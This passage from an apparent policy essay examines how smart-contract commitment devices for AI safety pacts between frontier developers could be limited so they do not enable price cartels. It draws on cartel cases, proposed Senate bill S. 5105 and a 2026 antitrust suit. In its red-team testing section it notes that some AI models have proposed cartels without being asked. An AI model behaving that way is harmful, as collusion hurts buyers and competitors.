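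A notice period works only if the pact renews automatically. If the pact expires every six months, B can punish a price cut in May by declining to renew in June. Expiry dates protect firms from outdated rules, but they also make this kind of punishment possible.

It may be best to allow quick exits for safety reasons and slow exits for any other reason. A firm that wanted to leave at once would have to convince an outside body that, for example, the limit was blocking a repair. B couldn't easily present its anger about a price cut as a safety emergency. The outside body would have to judge quickly and would sometimes wrongly hold a firm to a harmful limit.

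B could also punish A without leaving. It could report A for trivial breaches or, if both firms have to approve repairs to the device's code, refuse to approve them. Designers who restrict exit therefore have to restrict these powers too, or B will use them instead.

### The washing powder cartel

In April 2011, the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever for running a washing powder cartel with Henkel. The cartel grew out of an environmental initiative that the three companies ran through their trade association. The initiative aimed to cut the amount of powder people used per wash, the weight of the product and its packaging. It was legitimate until the companies added the cartel, unlike the technical agreement in the car emissions case, which was itself illegal.

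The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 13 kwietnia 2011 r* (2011), the Polish text of its official summary, describes what they did between January 2002 and March 2005. They agreed not to use the initiative to gain an advantage over one another and to keep market shares unchanged. They kept prices the same when they made packs lighter or smaller, and in some cases when they reduced the number of washes per pack. They stopped certain kinds of promotion during the changes. In late 2004, they agreed on an open price rise in particular markets, with the market leader going first. They also exchanged confidential information about prices and trading conditions.

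Keeping a pack's price the same while reducing the number of washes it provides raises the price per wash. If a hypothetical €10 pack goes from 50 washes to 45, each wash costs about 22 cents instead of 20. The initiative gave the companies a good opportunity to do this together because every pack was changing anyway.

The Commission found a single continuous infringement across eight countries that aimed to stabilise market positions and coordinate prices. It fined Procter & Gamble €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million. Henkel paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to the press release reproduced in WiredGov's *Antitrust*, the environmental objective did not require the companies to coordinate prices.

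The case shows that a legitimate pact can give rivals regular meetings, a shared timetable and a reason to discuss who will gain from the change. A purpose-limited device could have enforced only the weight limits, and the companies could still have agreed on the other terms in the same meetings. The case isn't direct evidence of linkage, because it doesn't show that a company threatened to abandon the initiative if another cut its prices.

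A safety pact can offer fewer of these opportunities. The firms can send proposals and test results to the outside body separately, so their commercial staff never have to meet. The body can also refuse any promise that safety measures will leave market shares unchanged. Such a promise removes the reward for adapting better than a rival, though it may sound fair to the firms.

### A second device without the limits

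Anyone can already write a price agreement into a smart contract on a public blockchain, so restricting one device may achieve very little. The firms and the public also need to be able to inspect the safety device's code, which means a cartel can copy the carefully tested software, remove the restrictions and run it somewhere else. If the restrictions also delay some useful safety terms, critics could fairly argue that they hinder safety without preventing collusion.

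Blockchain developers recognised the difficulty early. The Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) discusses a voting scheme in which minority voters lose part of their deposits to the majority. Voters have reason to distrust anyone who invites them to vote falsely, because that person might be planning to vote truthfully and collect their money. But blockchains are, in the article's words, "excellent devices for cryptographically secure agreements", and would-be colluders can use one to bind themselves and remove the distrust.

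A copy of the safety device would have no measurements to act on, however. Checking whether a laboratory has exceeded a training cap or hidden a failed test requires an inspector whom both firms trust and who has access to the laboratory's data centres and unreleased models. Few organisations could do this, and they can refuse to work for any other contract and encrypt their readings so that only the safety device can use them.

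That answers the objection for cartels that need the same measurements. Many cartels don't need them, because a published price is much easier to verify than the safety of a model.

| What the firms want to fix | What they have to check | Does withholding the safety measurements stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Published prices | A web page | No |
| Negotiated prices | Invoices and private contracts | No, since safety auditors never collect these |
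| Computing power used to serve customers | Data centre records or counters on chips | Largely |
| The quality of models on sale | Test scores | Partly, since anyone can test a released model |
| Release dates | Public announcements | No |

A cartel that fixes subscription prices might not need a contract. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, notes that pricing algorithms can monitor rivals automatically and respond to a price cut so quickly that undercutting is no longer profitable. Dorner doubted that algorithms would soon learn to collude by themselves in complicated markets, but a program can check a rival's web page and match its price without learning anything.

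A cartel that watches only published prices can miss a price cut, though. Suppose both firms promise to charge $20 a month, and A then raises its usage allowance from 100 tasks to 125. Its price per task falls from 20 cents to 16, but its published price is still $20. To prevent such cuts, the firms would also have to fix the allowance, then model quality, then discounts for large customers.

A separate French detergents cartel ran into this problem. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Laundry detergents cartel* (2011) reports fines of €367.9 million for four manufacturers that had coordinated prices and promotions. According to Living Economics' *Cleaning Up the Detergent Market*, differences between brands and the many special offers made cheating hard to detect. The cartel broke up after Unilever launched a 10 per cent discount. Henkel answered with 40 per cent off one of its products, and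 then Unilever and Procter & Gamble offered two packs for the price of one.

A price cartel between AI developers would have a similar problem with quality, which the safety device could accidentally help solve. If the device published each model's exact score on a test of general ability, a second contract could use the scores to check that neither firm was competing by offering a better model. The device should therefore report only whether a model is within the limit, though a second contract could still include terms that depend on that result. A capability limit would also help the cartel by keeping the two models more alike, which would leave fewer things for the firms to agree on.

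The objection is largely right about published prices, and the reply is strongest for output quotas. Purpose limits are still worth having if they block few useful safety terms, because the cartel then has to find its own source of facts and lock up its own money, which is hard to explain to accountants. Its members also can't tell their staff that the second contract is part of the safety work.

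### Paying firms to betray a cartel

An outsider can also use contracts to break up collusion. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed a method for a client who pays two cloud companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. If the companies secretly agree on a wrong answer, both can get paid without doing the work. The client can ask a trusted referee to redo the calculation, but this is expensive.

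The method uses two contracts to counter a third:

1. In the *Prisoner's contract*, each company leaves a deposit with the client. If only one cheats, it loses its deposit, and the honest company receives that money minus the referee's fee.
2. In the *Colluder's contract*, the companies respond in secret. The ringleader pays the other a bribe, and both leave a second deposit, which a company loses if it alone sends the right answer.
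3. In the *Traitor's contract*, the client offers immunity and a reward to the first company that reports the collusion. That company still sends the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its deposit in the Colluder's contract, and gives the client the right answer separately.

Here, w is each company's pay, c is the cost of the calculation, h is the referee's fee, d is the first deposit, b is the bribe and t is the deposit between the colluders. A company that stays honest while the other cheats earns z = w − c + d − h. The Prisoner's contract works on its own if d > c + h. The Colluder's contract defeats it if b < c and t > z + d − b. The table below uses w = 10, c = 6, h = 25, d = 40, b = 2 and t = 60, which meet all three conditions.

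| What the companies do | Ringleader | Other company |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work | 4 | 4 |
| Both cheat, with only the Prisoner's contract | 10 | 10 |
| Ringleader cheats and the other does the work, with only the Prisoner's contract | −40 | 19 |
| Both cheat under the Colluder's contract | 8 | 12 |
| Ringleader cheats and the other does the work, under the Colluder's contract | 20 | −41 |
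| Both cheat under the Colluder's contract, and the other reports it | −42 | 21 |

With only the Prisoner's contract, a company that expects its partner to cheat earns 19 by being honest and 10 by cheating. The Colluder's contract changes that 19 to −41, so both companies cheat. Once the Traitor's contract is added, the bribed company earns 21 by reporting the collusion and 12 by staying loyal. The ringleader can foresee this, so it never proposes the collusion. A company that makes a false report must pay the referee's fee, which leaves it with −21 instead of 4.

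Dong and colleagues prove that two rational companies will both do the work. Each contract cost less than $1 in transaction fees on Ethereum. They think another secret contract would be pointless because, once the referee steps in, a company's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But the colluders could write a contract that destroys both of their deposits whenever the client calls the referee over matching answers. Reporting would then leave the traitor with −41 in the example above. The model rules this out by assuming that money moves only among the parties. In practice, the reward would have to exceed the amount the colluders had put at risk, which the client might not know.

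Using this method against a price cartel would require someone to take the client's role. Buyers are too numerous to sign a contract with both firms, but a competition authority could offer the reward on their behalf, much as leniency programmes already reduce fines for firms that report a cartel. The referee's role would be harder to fill because the price that two firms would have charged under competition, unlike the result of a calculation, cannot be recomputed. The reward would therefore have to depend on evidence of the agreement itself.

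A second smart contract is unusually good evidence because it contains the terms, the deposits and the signatures. In Dong and colleagues' scheme, the traitor can give the client the address of the Colluder's contract. B's spoken threat to quit the safety pact leaves no such record, so rewards for betrayal are likely to work better against second devices than against linkage.

The exit rules also affect how large the reward must be. Suppose A reports the price agreement and B leaves the safety pact in revenge. With δ = 0.9 and S = a, A loses future income worth 18a, of which 9a comes from the pact. If B can't leave, a reward just above 9a is enough, as long as there is no secret deposit to lose as well.

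The authority should pay the reward from its own funds, so that no money passes between the firms, and should keep its findings about prices out of the safety device.

### Making collusion harder than safety work

Buterin's *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) uses "collusion" to mean any cooperation that harms people outside the group, such as price fixing or vote selling. Buterin argues that the danger arises when a group's ability to work together improves faster than that of the people it affects.

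Such groups are often unstable when they have three or more possible members. Suppose any two of three firms can seize a prize and divide it. A and B agree to take half each. C then offers A two-thirds, and A abandons B. B can then offer C more than the remaining third, and the bidding never ends. An unrestricted commitment device would let A and B lock in their first bargain before C could make either a better offer. With only two firms, no third firm can make a rival offer, so a pact with more members has some advantage even without restrictions on the device.

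Buterin also explains why companies that cooperate easily on something harmless may struggle to cooperate on something harmful. Ethereum's miners, for instance, could readily coordinate a change in the network's capacity but would have found it much harder to organise an attack on it. Companies planning something harmful may haggle over their shares until the talks fail, fear that a partner or an employee will expose them, or know that they are crossing a line. A lock on a door works partly by reminding people that they shouldn't go in. A device that doesn't accept price terms draws the same kind of line between the safety pact and the cartel.

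Some of Buterin's remedies depend on making behaviour hard to prove. A secret ballot discourages vote buying because a voter can't show the buyer how she voted. Developers could apply this to negotiated prices and sales volumes if the device and its chips were built not to certify them. A could still show B an invoice, but B couldn't be sure it was genuine. This wouldn't work for published prices, because buyers have to see them.

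Outsiders could also respond by copying the safety device and leaving out the colluding firms' power to approve changes. When a hostile group took over the blockchain Steem, users copied it to a new blockchain called Hive and deleted most of the coins used to vote for the takeover. But outsiders couldn't copy the firms' data centres, so the new safety device would work only if the firms joined it or a government required them to. To avoid this problem, the original agreement could provide that firms caught colluding lose their votes on the device's rules but remain bound by its safety terms. The authority could then punish the cartel without ending the safety pact.

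## Legal limits: unenforceable cartels and narrow antitrust exemptions

If firms A and B sign a contract to charge $20 a month and A then charges $15, an American court would refuse to enforce the contract, and EU law makes such agreements automatically void. But if A failed to pay for servers it had bought from B, the American court would order it to pay. Courts are therefore an old kind of purpose-limited device, since they enforce contracts in general but not contracts that fix prices.

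Courts have also ruled on ordinary sales connected to a cartel. In 1909, wallpaper makers were selling through a joint company at fixed prices, and a wholesaler refused to pay its bill. The US Supreme Court wouldn't make it pay, because the bill was itself part of the price-fixing scheme. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay because he and the seller had also agreed to keep onions off a futures market. The Court ordered him to pay, since he had received the onions and the sale made sense on its own.

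In the two cases, the outcome depended on whether enforcing the contract would carry out the illegal agreement. Under that test, a device could take A's deposit for releasing an untested model even if A and B had secretly fixed their prices.

However, a court's refusal to enforce a cartel agreement is a weak sanction against a smart contract, because B doesn't need a judge if the program has already confiscated A's deposit for undercutting. If A sued to get the money back, B could cite the rule that courts don't help one wrongdoer against another. American judges apply that rule less strictly in antitrust cases, so A might win, but it would first have to admit to price fixing.

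### Cartels that could go to court

Some countries used to enforce cartel contracts. In the 1890s, an association of wood pulp makers in Saxony agreed to sell only through a joint office. One member sold pulp on its own, and the association sued it for the penalty in their contract. In 1897 the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, upheld the contract. It reasoned that ruinously low prices could harm the whole economy as well as the producers. Firms were therefore allowed to combine to prevent them, unless they were trying to create a monopoly or exploit consumers.

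An official inquiry counted 385 German cartels in 1905. The ruling probably helped cartels spread, but they had been spreading before it, and tariffs protected them from foreign competition. The United States banned cartels in 1890 and then saw a huge wave of mergers. The economist George Bittlingmayer argued in 1985 that the ban was partly responsible, because firms that could no longer agree on prices could still combine into one company.

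Most cartels were legal in Finland for decades after the Second World War, and the authorities kept a register of them. In *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen studied the contracts of 109 Finnish manufacturing cartels and sorted their terms into 18 types of clause. Only a third of these types were about raising profits. The rest dealt with keeping members loyal, running the cartel and handling outside threats, so even legal cartels had to work hard to stay together.

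The cartels raised profits mainly by fixing prices, dividing markets or specialising, with each member making different products. They tended to use one of these methods in place of the others. Large cartels usually fixed prices, cartels that sold uniform goods divided markets, and small cartels specialised.

A cartel of frontier AI developers would have few members, and their products differ, so specialisation may be the form of collusion to watch for. Felstead gives the example of two laboratories agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, supposedly to avoid duplicating effort. A safety pact could include a similar division of work. It would be reasonable for one firm to study biological risks while another studied cyberattacks, but if each also agreed to build products only in the field it studied, they would have divided the market.

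*Cartels Uncovered*, by the same economists, estimates how common Finnish cartels were between 1951 and 1990, allowing for those that never appeared in the register. It found that cartels tended to last once formed, and that almost every manufacturing industry had one by the end of the period. But these firms didn't have to fear fines for price fixing, so the figures don't separate the effect of enforceable contracts from the effect of legality.

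The American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s had formed a cartel openly, before federal law banned such agreements, but they could not rely on judges to enforce it. Instead, they circulated weekly shipping figures and started a price war when they suspected cheating. The economist Robert Porter estimated that prices were about 66 per cent higher when the railways cooperated than during the price wars.

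So a device that doesn't enforce market terms can make cartels less stable, but we can't expect it to prevent them. To sustain their cartel, the railways needed only reliable figures and the ability to retaliate. This is another reason to keep sales data out of the device and to have an authority look for cartels that operate outside it.

### Why safety is a poor defence

American courts might also refuse to enforce the safety pact. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public.

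As Felstead explains, the Supreme Court regarded the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. It never asked whether cheap engineering made buildings collapse. Under the rule of reason, firms can argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition is harmful in their industry, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition and only Congress can make an exception.

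Under this rule, a release delay is much easier to defend as a product standard than as a limit on competition. Two firms might agree to test their models for self-copying before selling them because customers can't judge that danger themselves. Courts often accept product standards like this. But if the firms agree not to release anything before June because the race makes both of them careless, they are arguing that competition is too dangerous, as the engineers did. The prisoner's dilemma that justifies a commitment device is also an argument that competition is too dangerous.

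Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't part of any transaction. The scale is certainly different, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so harm to outsiders doesn't by itself distinguish AI from engineering.

A commitment device also makes the pact easier to prove in court. Felstead points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence that competitors have made an agreement. A signed smart contract holding two deposits would leave little doubt that an agreement existed. A statute requiring developers to stop at a certain level of danger would remove most of the problem, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy.

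### The Senate bill, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, S. 5105, would create the kind of exception the Court left to Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced it on 23 July 2026, mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, and it was still a proposal in early December 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

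The bill contains two exemptions. Subsection (a)(1) covers rivals that share information or help each other with an AI security risk. Subsection (a)(2) covers rivals that agree to delay or limit AI to reduce such a risk. The risks include theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other risks substantially more likely, so a limit on automated AI research could qualify.

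Both exemptions require an "exclusive purpose", but under the bill's definition an action still qualifies if "not more than an insubstantial part" of it serves other purposes. Suppose firms A and B delay their releases for 20 weeks. The tests take 18 weeks, and the firms add two more so that both can launch before Christmas. A tenth of the delay has a commercial purpose. The bill doesn't define "insubstantial", so a court would have to decide whether a tenth is too much.

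Counting weeks doesn't help if the firms want all 18 weeks for testing and also enjoy the higher prices. But the definition refers to parts of the *action*, so courts may ask whether each clause and each week has a safety reason. That would be easier to check than how much each motive influenced an executive.

A firm that claims the exemption has to prove it is more likely than not that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. If the evidence fits a safety pact and a cartel equally well, the firm loses. But the exemption is an *affirmative defence*, raised after someone has sued, so the firm may still spend years in court and have to hand over its emails. The device's records could help the firm show that each pause began with a failed test and ended with a pass, but not what its executives had hoped to gain.

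A firm that receives information also must use it for security purposes and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. Suppose B's safety staff learn that A's next model has failed a test and won't be ready until autumn. B's sales staff could use that to raise prices over the summer, so B would have to keep the information from them. A device that tells B only whether A is within an agreed limit would make those controls much simpler.

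Before they start a delay or limit, the firms must send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't require approval or a waiting period. A device could check that the notice exists before it activates a contract, but the notice wouldn't show that anyone had reviewed the terms.

The bill would also keep the notices secret by exempting them from freedom of information requests and allowing the department to use them only to seek injunctions. Some secrecy makes sense, because a notice might describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. But that doesn't justify hiding from buyers that two suppliers have agreed not to release anything until June. Congress could require the department to publish the parties' names, the type of restriction and its end date, and withhold the technical details. The existing law on joint research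 already requires a public notice from ventures that want its protection against triple damages.

The department's power to stop a pact is narrow too. It can get an injunction if the firms fail to prove their safety purpose, or if it shows that the pact is likely to increase AI security risks overall. The second ground is useful because (a)(2) also covers agreements to limit testing. Two firms might agree to skip an experiment because it is hazardous, or to save money, as the carmakers did with their small AdBlue tanks. But if the firms prove a safety purpose and the pact doesn't add to the risks, the department can't stop it, even if prices have soared. According to Felstead, a 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute, an American organisation, would have let the authorities seek an injunction against any anticompetitive conduct that its exemption covered. The institute's president supports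 the Senate bill.

### The ban on price fixing that covers half the bill

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. The bill's text is narrower, providing that subsection (a)(1) doesn't permit these practices or exchanges of price or cost information. It has no equivalent provision for subsection (a)(2), which covers agreements to delay or limit AI.

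This doesn't make price fixing legal under (a)(2), because firms still have to show that their agreement limits AI and that they made it to reduce a covered risk. But for several kinds of clause, the purpose test would be almost the only thing keeping price fixing illegal.

| Agreement between A and B | Does it fit the wording of (a)(2)? | What could keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither releases a model until it passes a safety test | Yes | The purpose test, if the safety reason is a pretext |
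| Each caps the computing power it uses to serve customers | Yes, since it limits deployment and use | The purpose test |
| A serves only hospitals and B serves only banks | Arguably, since each limits its deployment | The purpose test |
| Neither charges less than $20 | Doubtful, though firms might argue that a high price limits use | The wording, then the purpose test |
| Each tells the other its planned prices | No, since this is an exchange of information | The ban that applies to (a)(1) |

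The second row is the most worrying. In the earlier example with two identical firms, a cap on each firm's sales raised the price from 10 to 55, even though the cap did not set a price. A and B could defend such a cap by pointing out that fewer running copies of a model can do less damage. Because this is true, the cap would be hard to challenge as a sham.

The drafters may have left (a)(2) out of the ban because a release delay itself restricts output, and opponents might call it a boycott or a division of the market. Congress could avoid that problem by applying the bans on fixing prices, dividing customers and exchanging price information to both subsections, and by stating that a delay tied to a specific safety test isn't itself a breach. Caps on serving customers would need a separate rule.

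Without such changes, a purpose-limited device would be stricter than the law. Its list of permitted terms could exclude the middle three rows of the table regardless of the firms' intent. A judge who had to apply the purpose test would review only the pacts that someone had challenged.

### What the bill borrows from cybersecurity

Supporters present the bill as an extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, and help each other respond. Its antitrust exemption, like (a)(1), covers only sharing and assistance.

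| | 2015 Act | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals may do | Share cyber threat information and help each other | Share AI risk information, help each other, and agree to delay or limit AI |
| Purpose required | Cybersecurity | AI security, with at most an insubstantial part for other purposes |
| Where the ban on price fixing applies | The whole act | Information sharing only |
| Other exchanges it excludes | Price or cost information, customer lists and future competitive plans | Price or cost information |
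| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required before a delay or limit |

The new bill omits the reference to future competitive plans. Firms can't agree on a release delay without discussing release dates, so the drafters had reason to leave the reference out of (a)(2). Its absence from (a)(1) is harder to justify, because a company can warn a rival about a stolen model without revealing what it will sell next year. The purpose test and the internal controls would still apply if a company did reveal such plans.

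Experience with the 2015 Act supports the first exemption better than the second, because two banks can share the address of a hostile server without delaying any service to their customers.

The 2015 Act also shows the risk of an expiry date. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, so anyone relying on the act must check whether it has been renewed again. S. 5105 has no expiry date. If Congress added one, a smart contract could keep punishing firms for early releases after their legal protection had ended. The contract should therefore return the deposits and stop when the exemption lapses.

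### A request for a waiver becomes evidence

The debate over exemptions intensified sharply on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought the government wouldn't have to join the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

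A waiver that covers only conversations would let laboratories compare test results or discuss what a common limit might look like, which resembles what (a)(1) allows. To bind one another to the limit, they would need a waiver that covers agreements, something like (a)(2). The exemption that Law360 describes would go further and allow a coordinated slowdown, so the two sides may be arguing about different things.

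Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

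In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, and a day later its policy chief confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that requesting an exemption shows the companies knew of the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

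The companies can reply that American law generally protects firms that ask the government for a change in the law, even when they ask together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs object to private coordination, not to requests for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just state similar views. The weeks of joint work are probably their best evidence, but that work could have been limited to lawful testing standards. They will also have to show what the slowdown cost subscribers.

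S. 5105 might not have protected the companies even if it had been law. They would have needed to notify the Justice Department first if they had agreed to slow down, though (a)(1) could have helped them if they had only shared information about risks.

Felstead sees a case for clearer protection because the fear of such lawsuits can deter even lawful cooperation. Suppose a court found that a pact had cost 20 million subscribers $2 each a month for six months. The damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after tripling. That is more than the $500 million deposit in the template for a training cap, so a firm could lose more by keeping its promise than by breaking it.

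Felstead doesn't want a general exemption. One of his proposals is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it may not cover a pause. He would make an exception for pauses linked to specific risks, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. S. 5105 requires the link to a risk, but its notices are secret and it sets no time limit.

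The administration has been hostile to the companies' request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thinks that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when AI companies seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). That combination could hurt buyers, since regulation can keep newcomers out while an exemption lets the established firms stop competing with each other. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and set out a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

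Most experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance to an exemption. One argued that officials can revise guidance when the technology changes, whereas a statute may stay in force long after it is outdated. Some suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Another expert thought a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law.

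Guidance seems sufficient for sharing accident reports or designing common tests, which probably don't break the law anyway. It is less useful for a binding release delay, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing, and *Professional Engineers* would still apply in those suits. Developers who want an enforceable delay therefore need legislation, even if S. 5105 allows more than they need.

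### Rewarding the first firm to confess

If firms misuse an exemption, the evidence may have to come from one of them. In the American leniency programme, the first firm to report a cartel and cooperate can escape criminal charges. If it also helps the cartel's victims, it can limit what it owes them to actual damages. The second firm to confess has to bargain for a lighter penalty, so each member has a reason to report first.

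Suppose two firms each expect another 30 in cartel profits. The penalty is 100, and the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the cartel on their own. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing but gives up the profits. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first.

| | The other firm stays silent | The other firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 30 − 20 = 10 | −100 |
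| Confess | 0 | −50 |

If each firm trusts the other, both stay silent and expect a payoff of 10. But if a firm thinks the chance that its partner will confess is above one in six, it does better to confess. Confessing is also better once the chance of discovery rises above 30 per cent, even if the partner is certain to stay silent.

Actual leniency programmes seem to work roughly this way. The economist Nathan Miller found that after the United States strengthened its programme in 1993, discoveries of cartels rose and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. He couldn't observe cartels that remained hidden, so he had to infer the deterrence from the pattern of discoveries.

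A safety pact could weaken leniency programmes by discouraging firms from confessing. Even if the exit rules stop B from leaving in revenge, A may stay silent if the device would take its deposit for breaching confidentiality. The permitted-terms list should therefore exclude any clause that penalises a firm for reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. It should also let the firm remain in the safety pact afterwards, since leniency programmes require it to leave the cartel but there is no reason for them to make it abandon its safety tests.

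The secrecy rule in S. 5105 would also make it harder to prosecute firms that lie about the purpose of a delay. Suppose A confesses that a six-month delay was a cover for higher prices. The Justice Department would already have the firms' notice, but the bill allows it to use the notice only in connection with an injunction, so it would have to build a criminal case from the documents A handed over. Congress could solve this by letting prosecutors use a notice once there was independent evidence that the firms had lied about the purpose of the delay.

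## Testing a device on limits proposed in 2026

A competition authority that had to approve a commitment device could run most of the following tests before the device took effect. It couldn't rely on the designers' assurances or wait years for a court to uncover a cartel.

| Step | What the testers do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the clauses | Match each clause to an entry on the permitted-terms list, then read the clauses together | A clause fits no entry, has a number outside the permitted range, or fits only because the entry is vague |
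| 2. Vary the market | Change prices and sales, and keep the safety facts the same | Any payment, order or message changes, or arrives at a different time |
| 3. Attack the list | Ask a separate team to raise the firms' simulated joint profits using permitted clauses only | The clauses reproduce a large part of a cartel's price rise |
| 4. Check the forecast | After launch, compare prices, output and the entry of new firms with a forecast made beforehand | Prices stay above the forecast range, or output and entry stay below it |
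| 5. Let it expire | Switch the device off after a fixed period unless an outside body approves it again | The device runs on without approval, or the body renews it without reading the results of step 4 |

In the first step, the testers should add clauses of their own. Some should be disguised price terms, and others should be plainly harmless, such as a promise to report accidents. Without the harmless clauses, a device that refused everything would get a perfect score.

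### Varying the market in two places

The second step tests for non-interference, the property that market data never affect what the device does. The testers can replay a month of safety readings twice, once with firm A charging $20 and once with A charging $15, and compare everything the device does. A device with no input for prices easily passes this test.

The harder version of the test changes the market and lets the device's readings respond. One clause that looked acceptable on the list requires each firm to use at least 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research. Firm A uses 100 units of computing power, 5 of them for safety research. It cuts its price, wins customers and rents 40 more units to serve them. Its safety research hasn't changed, but its share has fallen to 3.6 per cent, so the device takes its deposit. A has lost its deposit because of a price cut, even though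 the device has no data on prices. The effect is small, since A could comply by renting another two or three units for safety research, but an outside body could avoid it by setting a fixed amount of safety research for each firm at the start.

Replays can also miss a contract's rare trigger, such as a price of exactly $19.37. So this step works best as a check on fixed templates with proofs and can't replace them.

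### A score for the third step

The attacking team should have no part in writing the list, and its pay should depend on how much damage it does. It can use AI models as well as people, since some models have proposed cartels without anyone asking them to. A simple score for its success is the share of a cartel's price rise that permitted clauses can reproduce:

score = (price with the clauses − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

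In the earlier market, where the price is 10 under competition and 55 under monopoly, a clause that yields a price of 40 scores 30/45, or 67 per cent. The team chooses the numbers in the clause, so the score should be the highest that any numbers within the permitted ranges produce.

The score leaves out harm that doesn't show up in prices. The carmakers with the small AdBlue tanks would have scored about zero, because the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust, while the carmakers' customers gained. The team should therefore also report the rise in joint profits and any loss of quality. If profits rise a lot and the score is zero, someone needs to find out where the money comes from. It may come from honest savings on research or from skipping a safety test that both firms have agreed not to run.

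There is no natural pass mark. I would start to question a clause at about 10 per cent, but a regulator might accept a higher score if the clause prevented a serious danger. A low score shows only that this team failed with this model of the market.

### Forecasting before launch

AI prices may fall quickly even in a cartel, so the fourth step can't just compare prices before and after the device starts. Suppose a task costs 20 cents at the start. Independent forecasters expect the price to fall to 10 cents within a year without the pact, and to 11 cents if the firms keep the pact and compete honestly. The actual price a year later is 15 cents. Buyers are paying a quarter less than before, but over a third more than they should under an honest pact.

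The gap could have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of chips. The authority can check whether firms outside the pact raised their prices too. If they didn't, it has reason to look for a side bargain, which none of the first three steps can detect. The price data go to the authority and never to the device.

In the fifth step, the outside body should decide whether to renew the limit without giving the firms a vote, since either firm could block renewal to punish the other for a price cut. The body also has to start its review early enough that a useful limit doesn't lapse because of a late meeting.

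### Three clauses to test

The results below are the author's analysis, and nobody has run these tests on a real device. The first clause is a control that should fail. The second limits *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The third requires developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

| Clause | On the list? | Does it react to prices or sales? | Highest score | Result |
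|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for serving users | No | Yes | 100% | Fails |
| Limit on perplexity | Not as published | No | 22% | A device could enforce it, but developers could evade it cheaply |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes, if it has a precise definition | No | About 2% | A device could enforce it if evaluators can see how developers use their models |

The control measures the chips or operations that a firm uses to serve its customers. A firm could game it by renting capacity through a partner or by using less computation for each answer. The cap benefits both firms at buyers' expense.

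A general cap on serving users fails the first step because it isn't on the list. If someone had added it by mistake, the second step would catch it. If the cap is 30 subscriptions each, and A cuts its price from 40 to 35 and serves the extra customers, its reading goes over the cap and the device takes its deposit. In the third step, the team would choose a cap of 22.5 and score 100 per cent. No device can enforce this clause without market data, because the figure the clause limits is a measure of sales.

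### What perplexity measures

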